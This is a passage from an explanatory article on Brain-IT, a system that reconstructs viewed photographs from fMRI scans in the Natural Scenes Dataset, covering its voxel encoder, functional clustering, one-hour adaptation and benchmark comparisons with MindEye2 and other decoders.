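| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |

For voxel A, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. If the picture is mirrored, A's predicted response drops to 0.36, because the edges are now on the other side. B's stays at 0.45, because B responds to a face anywhere in the picture. In the real encoder, the 256 numbers of the embedding produce both sets of weights, so they encode where in the picture a voxel responds and what it responds to.

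Nobody tells the encoder any of this about a voxel. The embeddings start as random numbers, and training adjusts them, along with the shared network, to reduce the loss

loss = 0.1 × mean squared error − 0.9 × cos(predicted, measured)

The cosine measures whether the predicted pattern across voxels has the right shape, regardless of its overall strength. None of this requires two people to have seen the same photographs, which suits the NSD because its participants share only the test set. Training on all eight people takes about a day on one graphics card.

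To score the encoder, Beliy and colleagues squared the correlation between a voxel's predicted and measured responses, then divided the result by the share of the voxel's variation that the picture can explain. A perfect encoder would score 1. Theirs averaged 0.69 over participants 1, 2, 5 and 7, compared with 0.58 for a recent encoder from Hossein Adeli and colleagues and 0.49 for a linear regression on DINOv2's features. The lead was smaller on data preprocessed differently, where their encoder's plain correlation was 0.392 and the best competitor's was 0.358.

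Training on several people improved predictions for each of them, compared with models trained on one person's data. The gain was about 7% for participant 1, who had some of the best data, and about 15% for participant 8, who had the worst. Adding the NSD to two older datasets, from 3-tesla and 4-tesla scanners, improved predictions for those as well. The length of the embedding made little difference. The median correlation for participant 1 was 0.517 with 64 numbers per voxel and 0.524 with 1,024.

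Beliy and colleagues also replaced the attention steps with a common space for whole scans, and the predictions became much worse. This result supports voxel-level sharing only for encoders, which have to produce a different scan for each person. A decoder produces pictures, which have the same form for everyone. In the encoder paper's appendix, Beliy and colleagues accept that converting whole scans to a common space is valid for decoding.

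### From voxel embeddings to 128 clusters

Together, the eight participants have 315,647 voxels in this version of the NSD. To sort them into functional clusters, Beliy and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the encoder's embeddings. The model treats the embeddings as a cloud of points made up of 128 overlapping blobs. Each blob k has a centre μₖ, a spread Σₖ and a share πₖ of all the points. The probability that a voxel with embedding e belongs to blob k is

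P(k | e) = πₖ N(e; μₖ, Σₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(e; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

where N is the bell curve in many dimensions. The usual fitting procedure alternates between two calculations. It works out the probabilities from the current blobs, then moves and reshapes the blobs to fit the points that probably belong to them, and repeats this until little changes. Each voxel ends up in a single cluster.

Assigning each voxel to the nearest centre would ignore how widely the blobs spread. Suppose embeddings had only one number, and two equally common blobs had centres at 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. A voxel at 1.8 is closer to the first centre, but the first blob is narrow and few of its voxels lie that far out, so the voxel has a 58% probability of belonging to the second.

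The clustering doesn't use information about which person a voxel comes from or where it is in the brain. A cluster can therefore combine voxels that anatomical alignment would keep apart, such as voxels from separate places in one brain and voxels from slightly different places in another.

### Predicted scans for photographs nobody saw

The encoder also provides extra training data for Brain-IT. COCO, the source of the NSD's photographs, includes about 120,000 unlabeled ones. Beliy and colleagues used the encoder to predict how each of the eight participants would respond to every one of them. Each pass through the training data includes all the real scans and all of these extra photographs, with each photograph paired with the predicted scan of one randomly chosen participant.

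Predicted scans can contain about as much usable information as real ones. In the encoder paper, Beliy and colleagues tested this with MindEye, the predecessor of MindEye2, which had been trained on participant 1's real scans. It reconstructed the test photographs from real scans and from predicted ones with almost the same average error (26.97 and 27.00), although SSIM was a little lower for the predicted scans (0.123 compared with 0.139).

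These scans help even though the encoder learned from the same recordings as the decoder and adds no new measurement of anyone's brain. Kim, Park and colleagues at Seoul National University and Microsoft Research Asia investigated this in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026). They removed one category of object at a time, such as animals, from a participant's training photographs. Then they tested the decoder on photographs from the missing category, using an object detector to check how often its pictures contained the right object.

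With MindEye2's design and participant 1, adding predicted scans for photographs of the missing category recovered 64% of the lost performance. Adding the same number of predicted scans for other photographs recovered 2%, and pairing the right photographs with the wrong predicted scans recovered 12%. Most of the benefit therefore came from matching each photograph with a suitable predicted scan, rather than from having more training data.

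Kim and colleagues traced the encoder's knowledge to its image network. In a test with animals, an encoder built on DINOv2 recovered 57% of the loss, while one built on an untrained network recovered 3%. DINOv2 had already learned to describe animals from ordinary photographs, and the encoder had learned from other pictures how a voxel's response depends on such descriptions. The encoder could therefore predict the response to a zebra fairly well without a scan of anyone looking at one. A decoder lacks this advantage because it has to learn which patterns of brain activity indicate a zebra.

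Kim and colleagues also estimated how much real scanning the predicted scans replace. Adding them improved Brain-IT's scores about as much as using 1.9 times as many real photographs would have. For this estimate, they added three predicted scans for every real photograph, which gave far fewer than the 120,000 that Beliy and colleagues use when data is limited.

### How much the clusters and predicted scans matter

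Beliy and colleagues retrained Brain-IT without the predicted scans, with clusters based on anatomy, and with different numbers of clusters. For the anatomical version, they grouped voxels by their coordinates on a standard brain surface. These are some of the results with the full 40 hours of data, averaged over four participants:

| Version | Pixel correlation | SSIM | Inception | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
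| Standard (128 functional clusters) | 0.386 | 0.486 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Without predicted scans | 0.365 | 0.494 | 96.5% | 95.2% |
| Anatomical clusters | 0.378 | 0.491 | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| 8 functional clusters | 0.379 | 0.492 | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| 256 functional clusters | 0.391 | 0.487 | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| 512 functional clusters | 0.392 | 0.491 | 97.4% | 96.1% |

Most of these differences are small. The predicted scans have the largest effect, raising two-way identification with CLIP by 1.2 percentage points. Functional clusters are better than anatomical ones by 0.8 points. Every alternative in the table has a slightly higher SSIM than the standard version. The paper gives no error bars for these tests, so some of the smallest differences could be due to chance variation between training runs.

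The anatomical version scores almost the same as the one with only eight functional clusters, so with plenty of data the kind of grouping matters about as little as the number of clusters. The kind of grouping could matter more with one hour of data, which leaves less to learn the voxel embeddings from, but Beliy and colleagues didn't repeat these tests with little data. They say shared functional clusters make fast adaptation possible, which is plausible, but none of their experiments isolates this effect.

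### Adapting to a new person

Adaptation starts from a trained encoder and a trained Brain-IT, and goes as follows:

1. The new person looks at photographs in the scanner. The researchers give each of the person's voxels an embedding in the encoder and train only these embeddings, keeping the rest of the encoder frozen.
2. The finished embeddings determine which of the 128 existing clusters each voxel joins. They also serve as the starting values for the voxel embeddings in BIT.
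3. The adapted encoder predicts the new person's responses to extra photographs.
4. The researchers train BIT's voxel embeddings for this person on the real and predicted scans together. For the semantic branch, they go through both steps of the original training. All other weights stay frozen, including the image generator's.

The encoder needs little data for the first step. In the encoder paper, Beliy and colleagues trained it on participants 2 to 7 and adapted it to participant 1. With 100 photographs, it predicted participant 1's responses better than a model trained from scratch on all 9,000 of that person's training photographs. The method also worked for people in the older datasets from weaker scanners, although in the 4-tesla dataset the advantage was not statistically significant with 100 photographs (p = 0.17) but was with 200.

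The number of unknowns helps to explain this. With the shared network frozen, fitting a voxel in the encoder means finding 256 numbers, and a one-hour session gives up to 750 responses for that voxel. In MindEye2, each of the 4,096 numbers in the common list depends on 13,000 to 18,000 weights, one per voxel, and the same session gives at most 750 scans to set them. MindEye2 penalises large weights to keep the layer from fitting noise, but this can't supply the missing information.

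The count is less favourable in step 4. BIT has an embedding of 512 numbers for each voxel, or about 20 million numbers per branch for a new person. It trains them jointly because a picture depends on all the voxels. An hour of scans couldn't determine that many numbers from random starting values. Training can still succeed because the embeddings start from the encoder's estimates, the frozen network restricts what they can do, and the predicted scans add many more examples.

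Data from other people are especially valuable to the encoder when there is little data from the new person. Kim and colleagues compared predicted scans from an encoder pretrained on other participants with those from an encoder trained only on the new person, using MindEye2 as the decoder. The encoder trained only on the new person gave about a quarter of the pretrained encoder's improvement with 225 real photographs, and about three-quarters with 9,000.

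A small set of photographs also leaves the decoder with few examples of some kinds of object. In random sets of 225, Kim and colleagues found that on average 31.5 of COCO's 80 object categories appeared in five photographs or fewer. When they removed a group of categories from one participant's data but left it in the other participants', Brain-IT's rate of reproducing the right object for those categories fell by over a third, from 0.495 to 0.312, while MindEye2's fell from 0.443 to 0.096. Brain-IT is apparently much better at applying what it learned from other brains.

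Adaptation doesn't always require training. *Meta-Learning an In-Context Transformer Model of Human Higher Visual Cortex* presents BraInCoRL, an encoder from another group. It uses a few pictures and a voxel's responses to them, given as input, to predict the voxel's responses to other pictures without changing any weights. In principle, such an encoder could replace the first step, but its embeddings would have to fit Brain-IT's clusters.

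### Results with one hour of data

Beliy and colleagues compared Brain-IT at one hour with MindEye2 and with MindTuner, which Zixuan Gong and colleagues published in 2025. The last column gives MindEye2's scores at 40 hours. The EfficientNet and SwAV rows give distances between embeddings from those image networks, so lower is better.

| Measure | MindEye2, 1 hour | MindTuner, 1 hour | Brain-IT, 1 hour | MindEye2, 40 hours |
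|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel correlation | 0.195 | 0.224 | 0.331 | 0.322 |
| SSIM | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.473 | 0.431 |
| AlexNet, early layer | 84.2% | 87.8% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| AlexNet, later layer | 90.6% | 93.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Inception | 81.2% | 84.8% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| CLIP | 79.2% | 83.5% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| EfficientNet distance | 0.810 | 0.780 | 0.648 | 0.619 |
| SwAV distance | 0.468 | 0.440 | 0.370 | 0.344 |

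With one hour of scan data, Brain-IT does much better than MindEye2 and MindTuner on every measure. In two-way identification with CLIP, its error rate is 7.0%, compared with 20.8% for MindEye2 and 16.5% for MindTuner.

Brain-IT with one hour of data scores better than MindEye2 with 40 hours on pixel correlation, SSIM and the early layer of AlexNet. The two tie on AlexNet's later layer and on CLIP, and MindEye2 scores better on Inception and both distance measures. Brain-IT is therefore better at reproducing the look and layout of the picture, while MindEye2 is slightly better on most measures of content. Beliy and colleagues fairly describe the two as "comparable".

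Brain-IT performs worse with one hour of scans than with 40. Its pixel correlation falls from 0.386 to 0.331, and its error rate with CLIP nearly doubles, from 3.6% to 7.0%. But MindEye2's pixel correlation falls much further, from 0.322 to 0.195.

Nobody outside the Weizmann group appears to have repeated the one-hour result with the same method. The nearest independent test is by Kim and colleagues, who trained Brain-IT without the 120,000 predicted scans. With a participant's scans for 9,000 photographs, they got a pixel correlation of 0.362 and a CLIP score of 95.6%. Beliy and colleagues had reported 0.365 and 95.2% for that version, so Kim and colleagues closely reproduced the full-data result.

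With 225 photographs, each shown three times, Kim and colleagues got a pixel correlation of 0.149 for Brain-IT and 0.148 for MindEye2. Adding 675 predicted scans raised these to 0.174 and 0.184. All four scores are far below the 0.331 that Beliy and colleagues report for about the same amount of scanning.

The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues didn't use the adaptation procedure. They trained one model on all eight participants, and the person of interest supplied well under 1% of the real photographs, so that person's voxel embeddings may have had too little training. But the test indicates that Brain-IT's architecture alone isn't enough for good results with an hour of data. The advantage must come largely from the adaptation procedure, meaning the frozen network, the starting values from the encoder and the large number of predicted scans.

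The adaptation code is therefore important for checking the result. As of June 2026, the instructions Beliy and colleagues published with their code covered ordinary training and reconstruction but not adapting to a new person. Their roadmap listed the adaptation code as a separate item.

### Thirty and fifteen minutes

Beliy and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of data, for participant 1 only:

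| Measure | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel correlation | 0.336 | 0.378 | 0.396 |
| SSIM | 0.476 | 0.480 | 0.484 |
| AlexNet, early layer | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| AlexNet, later layer | 98.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Inception | 90.7% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| EfficientNet distance | 0.706 | 0.652 | 0.619 |
| SwAV distance | 0.404 | 0.372 | 0.348 |

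With less data, Brain-IT mostly gets worse at reproducing the content of an image. Cutting a new person's scan data from one hour to 15 minutes more than doubles the error rate on Inception, which measures content, from 4.1% to 9.3%. It hardly changes SSIM, which measures structural similarity.

Participant 1 is an unusually easy case. With one hour of data, this person's pixel correlation is 0.396, compared with an average of 0.331 across all four participants, so the other three must average about 0.31. The 15-minute figure of 0.336 is slightly higher than the one-hour average because it comes from Participant 1. The other participants would probably score clearly lower than Participant 1 with 15 minutes of data.

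Beliy and colleagues also equate 15 minutes with 450 fMRI samples, which doesn't match the pace of the NSD sessions. A new photograph appeared every four seconds, so 450 photographs take at least 30 minutes, or 36 minutes at the average session pace of 750 an hour. Even without the gaps between them, 450 photographs shown for three seconds each would take 22.5 minutes. A quarter of a session would contain about 188 photographs.

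So either the duration or the number of samples must be wrong, or the researchers counted samples in a way they didn't explain. The number seems more likely to be wrong, because 450 samples in 15 minutes would mean 1,800 in an hour, while a one-hour NSD session has only 750. If 450 is correct, the result reported for 15 minutes took more than half an hour of scanning.

### Do other systems need dozens of hours?

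An earlier system, MindEye2, also worked with one hour of data from a new person. In their 2024 paper on it, Scotti and colleagues wrote that previous systems needed dozens of hours of scanning per person to produce good results. They described their one-hour results as similar in quality to those of a model trained on one person with 40 times the data. Beliy and colleagues later made a similar claim for Brain-IT.

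Some systems need no training data from the new person. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Process-Inspired Architecture for Subject-Agnostic Brain Visual Decoding*, reconstruct video from the scans of people their model was not trained on. They report an average accuracy loss of 7% compared with conventional methods that need more than 12 hours of data from each person. *Toward Generalizing Visual Brain Decoding to Unseen Subjects* (2024) uses a simpler method, resizing every person's whole-brain scan to a common length and passing it to one network with no person-specific parts.

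Some other models therefore also need less than dozens of hours of scans. Beliy and colleagues can claim that, with one hour, Brain-IT produces pictures as good as those for which earlier systems needed about 40. Their own figures support this for the comparison with MindEye2.

### Who counts as a new person

The "new" people in these results are participants 1, 2, 5 and 7 of the NSD, with most of their data withheld. They were scanned in the same 7-tesla scanner as the people Brain-IT was trained on, did the same memory task, and looked at photographs from the same collection. Allen and colleagues had also selected them for clear brain signals and for keeping still. Someone scanned at a different hospital would differ from the training participants in several of these ways.

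The hour also covers only the training data. A person must still be scanned while viewing each picture that Brain-IT is to reconstruct. In the NSD, showing the 1,000 test photographs three times each took 3,000 viewings, enough to fill four more sessions.

For a fair test, the researchers also have to leave the new person out of all the earlier training, including that of the encoder and the clusters as well as Brain-IT itself. If that person's 40 hours of data had helped to shape the frozen weights, the one-hour scores would be too high. Scotti and colleagues state that they pretrained MindEye2 on seven participants and held out the eighth, and the encoder paper names the participants used for pretraining. The Brain-IT paper doesn't say outright who was left out, but its references to a new subject and to pretrained, frozen components strongly suggest that Beliy and colleagues excluded the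 person. This would have been practical, because training four versions of Brain-IT, each without one of the four participants, would take about 240 chip-hours.

The evidence that the method could work beyond the NSD is limited to the encoder, which Beliy and colleagues adapted to people scanned years earlier on 3-tesla and 4-tesla machines, some of whom had been shown only black-and-white pictures. They suggest that Brain-IT could be adapted to other datasets too, but all the reconstructions they report come from the NSD.

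## How does it compare with earlier systems?

Most of Brain-IT's recent competitors also use the NSD. This makes the systems fairly easy to compare, because they decode scans of the same four people viewing almost the same test photographs. Methods for reconstructing images from fMRI are older than the dataset, and Brain-IT reuses ideas from several of them.

### From picking a picture to reconstructing one

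In 2008, Kendrick Kay and colleagues in Jack Gallant's laboratory published *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*. Their system didn't create pictures. It started with a set of candidate photographs, one of which the participant had just seen, and picked the most likely one. To do this, an encoder E predicted the scan that each candidate x would produce, and the system compared the predictions with the real scan:

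choice = the x for which the correlation between E(x) and the measured scan is highest

Beliy and colleagues group this work with early methods that used handcrafted image features, where researchers decided in advance what each feature would describe, such as edges of a certain size and angle at a certain place. The method could identify photographs new to the encoder, but only if the right one was in the set.

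Thomas Naselaris and colleagues, also with Gallant, moved on to reconstruction in *Bayesian reconstruction of natural images from human brain activity* (2009). They combined the encoder with statistics about what pictures usually look like, using Bayes' rule:

P(picture | scan) ∝ P(scan | picture) × P(picture)

The encoder gives the probability of the scan given the picture. The prior, P(picture), is how common such pictures are. Suppose random speckle fits a scan twice as well as a photograph of a beach does, but pictures like the beach are a thousand times more common. The beach is then 500 times more probable than the speckle. Diffusion models now serve as this prior, but a prior strong enough to rule out speckle can also override the scan.

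### Deep networks

In *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity* (2019), Guohua Shen and colleagues replaced handcrafted features with those of a deep network trained to recognise images. They predicted the features from the scan, then adjusted a picture step by step until its features matched the predicted ones. Brain-IT's low-level branch works in much the same way.

Irani's group published its first system in the same year, in *From voxels to pixels and back* (Beliy, Gaziv and colleagues, 2019). Scans paired with photographs were scarce, so the researchers also trained on photographs that nobody had viewed in a scanner. They chained an encoder E to a decoder D and required the photograph x to survive the round trip:

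D(E(x)) ≈ x

The two networks can be trained on a photograph without its scan, by encoding the photograph and decoding the result back into the original. They can also be trained on a scan s without its photograph, by requiring that E(D(s)) ≈ s. Without any paired photographs and scans, however, the networks could reconstruct a photograph through a code that looks nothing like real brain activity, so paired examples remain essential.

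The group developed the idea further in a 2022 paper led by Guy Gaziv. According to Kim and colleagues, a fixed encoder provided the training signal for that paper's decoder, and reconstructions improved even for object categories missing from the training data. Brain-IT's 120,000 predicted scans are a later version of the same approach, but Brain-IT treats each predicted scan as an ordinary training example.

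Other groups predicted the internal codes of older image generators, such as generative adversarial networks. *ZEBRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a more recent decoder, describes the results as limited. Some of these systems could only reconstruct simple pictures of digits, and others did not capture both content and visual detail clearly.

### Diffusion models

In 2023, Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto used simple linear models to predict the inputs of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, from the scan. They left the generator unchanged. Furkan Ozcelik and Rufin VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser, also from 2023, kept the linear models but predicted different features for a different generator. Two-way identification rose from 82.1% to 90.9% with CLIP, and from 78.9% to 94.4% with AlexNet's early layer. Since both systems used linear models to make predictions from the scan,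 most of this improvement probably came from the choice of features and generator.

MindEye, which Paul Scotti and colleagues published later that year, used a large neural network in place of the linear models. Pixel correlation rose from Brain-Diffuser's 0.273 to 0.319. Like Brain-Diffuser, MindEye needed a separate model for each person.

Several systems from 2024 were trained on scans from more than one person. One of them, MindBridge, scored 94.7% on CLIP, better than MindEye's 93.3%, but its pixel correlation was only 0.151. Its pictures had the right kind of content, but often in the wrong places or colours.

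NeuroPictor, by Jingyang Huo and colleagues, converts every person's scan to a flat map of the same shape and uses it to adjust Stable Diffusion's internal features while the picture forms. NeuroVLA, by Guobin Shen and colleagues, divides the brain into patches in a shared anatomical space and connects the decoder to a language model. Beliy and colleagues see both systems as a step towards their own design, but object that each still predicts one description for the whole picture, which makes it hard to recover what appeared where in the picture. Brain-IT instead predicts a separate description for each part of the picture.

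### MindEye2 and what Brain-IT kept of it

MindEye2 (2024) is the most relevant earlier system because Brain-IT uses its image generator. MindEye2 passes each person's fMRI data through a linear layer specific to that person, then through a network that everyone shares. *NEURONS++* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses this design and describes the shared part as a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The shared network outputs a rough prediction of CLIP's features for the photograph.

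MindEye2 trains this prediction with a contrastive loss similar to the one in Brain-IT's low-level branch. To get more out of limited data, Scotti and colleagues also blend pairs of scans:

blended scan = λ · scan₁ + (1 − λ) · scan₂

If λ is 0.7, the prediction has to match the two photographs in a 70 to 30 ratio. The network rarely receives the same blend twice, so it can't succeed by memorising individual scans.

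A contrastive loss only requires the prediction to be closer to the right features than to the wrong ones. It can still be some distance from anything CLIP would produce for a real photograph, and the image generator handles such input badly. MindEye2 therefore has a diffusion prior, a small diffusion model that works on features instead of pictures. It learns to remove noise from true CLIP features, with the rough prediction as guidance:

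loss = ‖noise − estimate(noisy CLIP features, noise level, rough prediction)‖²

After training, the diffusion prior starts from pure noise and produces features that resemble CLIP's. When a scan is compatible with two photographs, the prior can produce features that fit one of them, though possibly the wrong one, whereas a squared loss favours an average that fits neither.

The generator then turns the features into a picture, and the ordinary version of SDXL refines it. ZEBRA follows the same procedure. Wang, Lu and colleagues explain that the refinement adds noise to the picture and runs only the second half of the diffusion steps, guided by a caption predicted from the scan.

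Brain-IT keeps MindEye2's generator and refinement, but replaces the linear layer and the residual network with BIT. It trains BIT and the generator together instead of using a diffusion prior. Its coarse picture is also better than MindEye2's blurry one, and it starts the diffusion process from that picture instead of mixing it into the finished result.

Brain-IT and MindEye2 share a generator, which helps locate the source of Brain-IT's advantage. Without a coarse picture, MindEye2 has a pixel correlation of 0.278 and Brain-IT's semantic branch has one of 0.336. With their coarse pictures, the two systems score 0.322 and 0.386. Brain-IT leads by about 0.06 in both cases, so its better coarse picture can't explain the whole advantage, much of which must already be present in the semantic branch.

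MindTuner, published by Zixuan Gong and colleagues in 2025, builds on the same general approach as MindEye2 and is designed mainly to adapt to a new person with less data. With an hour of scans, it performs better than MindEye2 but not Brain-IT. With the full data, its results are close to MindEye2's.

### Results with 40 hours of data

Beliy and colleagues compare Brain-IT with ten earlier systems. The table below gives the scores of the main ones, averaged over participants 1, 2, 5 and 7. Lower scores are better in the last two rows.

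| Measure | Takagi and Nishimoto | Brain-Diffuser | MindEye | NeuroPictor | NeuroVLA | MindEye2 | MindTuner | Brain-IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel correlation | 0.246 | 0.273 | 0.319 | 0.229 | 0.265 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.386 |
| SSIM | 0.410 | 0.365 | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.357 | 0.431 | 0.421 | 0.486 |
| AlexNet, early layer | 78.9% | 94.4% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 93.1% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
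| AlexNet, later layer | 85.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Inception | 83.8% | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 97.3% |
| CLIP | 82.1% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 97.5% | 93.0% | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| EfficientNet distance | 0.811 | 0.728 | 0.648 | 0.639 | 0.633 | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.564 |
| SwAV distance | 0.504 | 0.421 | 0.377 | 0.350 | 0.321 | 0.344 | 0.340 | 0.320 |

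Brain-IT has the best score on seven of the eight measures. The exception is CLIP, on which NeuroVLA scores 97.5% and Brain-IT 96.4%. Beliy and colleagues write in their introduction that Brain-IT outperforms previous methods on all standard measures, which slightly overstates the results in their table.

Brain-IT's lead over earlier systems is clearest in how well it reproduces the look and layout of the viewed images. The best score for pixel correlation had hardly changed since MindEye in 2023, and Brain-IT raised it by 20%. On the measure based on an early layer of AlexNet, Brain-IT's error rate was 1.6%, compared with 3.5% for NeuroPictor.

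The content scores are closer. NeuroVLA comes within half a point of Brain-IT on Inception and within 0.001 on SwAV, despite its low pixel correlation. It would be hard to choose between the two systems from these figures if only the kind of thing in the photograph mattered. Brain-IT is the only system in the table that both scores well on content and has a pixel correlation above 0.33.

### Why the two-way scores saturate

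Every system in the table except Takagi and Nishimoto's linear one scores above 90% on all four two-way measures. On CLIP, Brain-IT scores 96.4% and MindEye2 scores 93.0%. This 3.4-point difference roughly halves the number of wrong photographs that match the reconstruction better than the right one does, from an average of about 70 out of 999 to about 36.

The errors behind this average must also be concentrated in some of the pictures, while many others have few or none. For participant 1, the right photograph beats all 999 wrong ones in about four in ten of Brain-IT's reconstructions. That would almost never happen if every wrong photograph had an independent 3.6% chance of beating the right one.

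An invented set of 1,000 reconstructions shows what this does to the score:

| Number of reconstructions | Wrong photographs that match better, before | After an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 10 | 0 |
| 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Average | 36 | 32 |
| Two-way score | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Right photograph ranked first | 40% | 80% |

The improvement doubles the number of reconstructions that match their own photograph better than any other, but it raises the two-way score by only 0.4 points. That score is an average that depends mostly on the 200 failures, which haven't changed.

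The stricter test on participant 1, in which the right photograph must rank first, is therefore more informative. Beliy and colleagues used CLIP's features for this test and added two other measures. One of them, LPIPS, is a distance between image-network features that agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. A lower LPIPS score means a closer match.

| System | Right photograph ranked first of 1,000 | SSIM in colour | LPIPS |
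|---|---|---|---|
| MindTuner | 23.1% | 0.371 | 0.638 |
| MindEye2 | 23.8% | 0.383 | 0.624 |
| NeuroPictor | 25.5% | 0.375 | 0.628 |
| Brain-IT | 39.3% | 0.472 | 0.596 |

Brain-IT succeeds about one and a half times as often as NeuroPictor, the next best. Its lead on LPIPS is much smaller, at about 4% over MindEye2. MindTuner has the best two-way CLIP score of the three older systems but comes last when the right photograph has to rank first. The two-way scores are averages over four people, so the comparison isn't exact, but MindTuner's change in rank suggests that differences of half a point don't mean much.

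This test does not include NeuroVLA, the only system that beats Brain-IT on two-way identification with CLIP, so nobody knows whether NeuroVLA would also win when the right photograph has to rank first. Beliy and colleagues needed each system's reconstructed images for the test, and used those that were public or that other researchers sent on request.

### Two further checks on the scores

Kim and colleagues checked content more directly with an object detector. To avoid counting the detector's mistakes against a decoder, they included only photographs in which both the detector and COCO's human-made labels identified the object. A perfect copy would therefore score 100%.

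Without its predicted scans, Brain-IT reproduced the exact kind of object 49.5% of the time, compared with 44.3% for MindEye2 and 33.0% for Brain-Diffuser. Its two-way score with CLIP on the same photographs was 95.0%, so a system can pass nearly all the two-way comparisons and still get the object wrong about half the time.

Kim and colleagues also gave credit for anything in the same broad category, such as a giraffe when the photograph showed a zebra. On this measure, Brain-IT scored 67.2% and MindEye2 66.2%, so the two are about equally good at recognising that there was an animal, though Brain-IT is better at getting the right animal.

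SSIM has a different weakness. Scores are still far from the maximum, but they barely reflect how much a decoder has learned. When Kim and colleagues cut a participant's training photographs from 9,000 to 225, Brain-IT's pixel correlation fell by more than half, while its SSIM fell only from 0.501 to 0.479. Even with 225 photographs, its SSIM was much higher than the 0.376 that MindEye2 scored with all 9,000.

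Brain-IT's lead on SSIM probably reflects the general appearance of its pictures, such as their smoothness, more than their accuracy. Older results fit this explanation. Takagi and Nishimoto's system has a higher SSIM than Brain-Diffuser, MindEye, NeuroPictor and NeuroVLA, but all four score much higher than it does on the two-way measures.

### How fair is the comparison?

For most of the comparison, Beliy and colleagues relied on scores published by other researchers. Scotti and colleagues had already recalculated several of the older scores with each system's own code, which removes some inconsistencies but leaves others.

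The last sessions of the NSD became public only after a modelling contest in 2023, so some older systems were trained on 37 sessions per person instead of 40. The scores for several systems, including NeuroVLA, NeuroPictor and MindBridge, are based on 982 test photographs instead of the full 1,000. Neither difference is likely to change the ranking. Even if NeuroVLA could only guess on the 18 missing photographs, including them would lower its CLIP score from 97.5% to about 96.6%, still just above Brain-IT's.

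The three missing sessions are about 8% of the data. Kim and colleagues found that decoders were still improving at 9,000 photographs, so the extra sessions would have helped the older systems a little. But even when Kim's team gave MindEye2 three predicted scans for every real photograph, its pixel correlation rose by only 0.034, about half of Brain-IT's published lead.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that Brain-IT used more data. It uses about 40,000 voxels per person, while MindEye2 and Brain-Diffuser use about 15,000. Allen and colleagues selected the 15,000 that respond most to pictures, so the other 25,000 may add little, but nobody appears to have measured how much. Brain-IT also trained on predicted scans, which MindEye2 did not have.

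Kim and colleagues retrained three of the systems on the same photographs, with and without predicted scans. This is the closest thing to an independent test of Brain-IT's lead. With 9,000 photographs per person, they got these results:

| System | Predicted scans | Pixel correlation | AlexNet, early layer | Inception | EfficientNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | no | 0.258 | 94.4% | 88.2% | 0.770 |
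| Brain-Diffuser | yes | 0.273 | 95.5% | 90.1% | 0.749 |
| MindEye2 | no | 0.278 | 95.6% | 94.9% | 0.621 |
| MindEye2 | yes | 0.312 | 96.9% | 96.1% | 0.604 |
| Brain-IT | no | 0.362 | 98.0% | 96.8% | 0.584 |
| Brain-IT | yes | 0.371 | 98.7% | 97.2% | 0.566 |

Brain-IT without predicted scans beats MindEye2 with them on all four measures, so its lead doesn't depend on the extra training data. Predicted scans help MindEye2 more, though, which narrows the gap. On SwAV distance, however, where lower is better, MindEye2 with predicted scans is slightly ahead of Brain-IT without them, at 0.330 against 0.336. With only 225 photographs per person, the two systems are about level.

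MindEye2's pixel correlation was 0.278 in this test, compared with 0.322 in its published results. Scotti and colleagues also reported 0.278 before refinement and blending, so Kim and colleagues may have left out the blending. If so, Brain-IT's lead on pixel correlation is somewhat smaller than it looks. Each system also used its usual set of voxels, so the test can't separate the effect of Brain-IT's design from that of its larger input.

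All of these results come from brain scans of four people, and the ranking against 1,000 photographs comes from only one person's. The NSD's weaknesses as a test, including the similarity between its training and test photographs, also affect the results.

### Systems published since Brain-IT

As of November 2026, no newer system appears to have beaten Brain-IT's 40-hour results, though NEURONS++ seems to at first sight. In October 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues reported that this system, which reconstructs both photographs and video, had the highest pixel correlation of those they compared, at 0.355. They listed Brain-IT at 0.331.

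That figure and the other seven Brain-IT scores in the table are results with one hour of data from the new person. NEURONS++ used the full data, and it scores worse than Brain-IT with 40 hours on all eight measures, including pixel correlation (0.355 against 0.386), two-way identification with CLIP (93.8% against 96.4%) and SwAV distance (0.365 against 0.320).

Wang and colleagues also published separate scores for each participant, which few of these comparisons include. NEURONS++'s pixel correlation was 0.424 for participant 1 and 0.311 for participant 7. That difference is almost twice as large as the one between Brain-IT and MindEye2, so a score from a single participant is of little use for comparing systems unless both were tested on the same person.

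In another 2026 paper, *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues added scans predicted by a general encoder called TRIBE v2 to the training data of a decoder called DynaDiff. Averaged over the same four participants, pixel correlation rose from 0.055 to 0.145 and identification with AlexNet's early layer rose from 86.2% to 90.9%. Both improved scores are well below Brain-IT's.

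Doubling the number of predicted scans reduced the benefit, but in Kim and colleagues' experiments with MindEye2, larger amounts generally continued to help a little. This may be because Kim and colleagues' encoder predicted each individual's responses, while the TRIBE v2 scans represented a generic brain. The decoders also differed, so the comparison can't show whether this is the reason.

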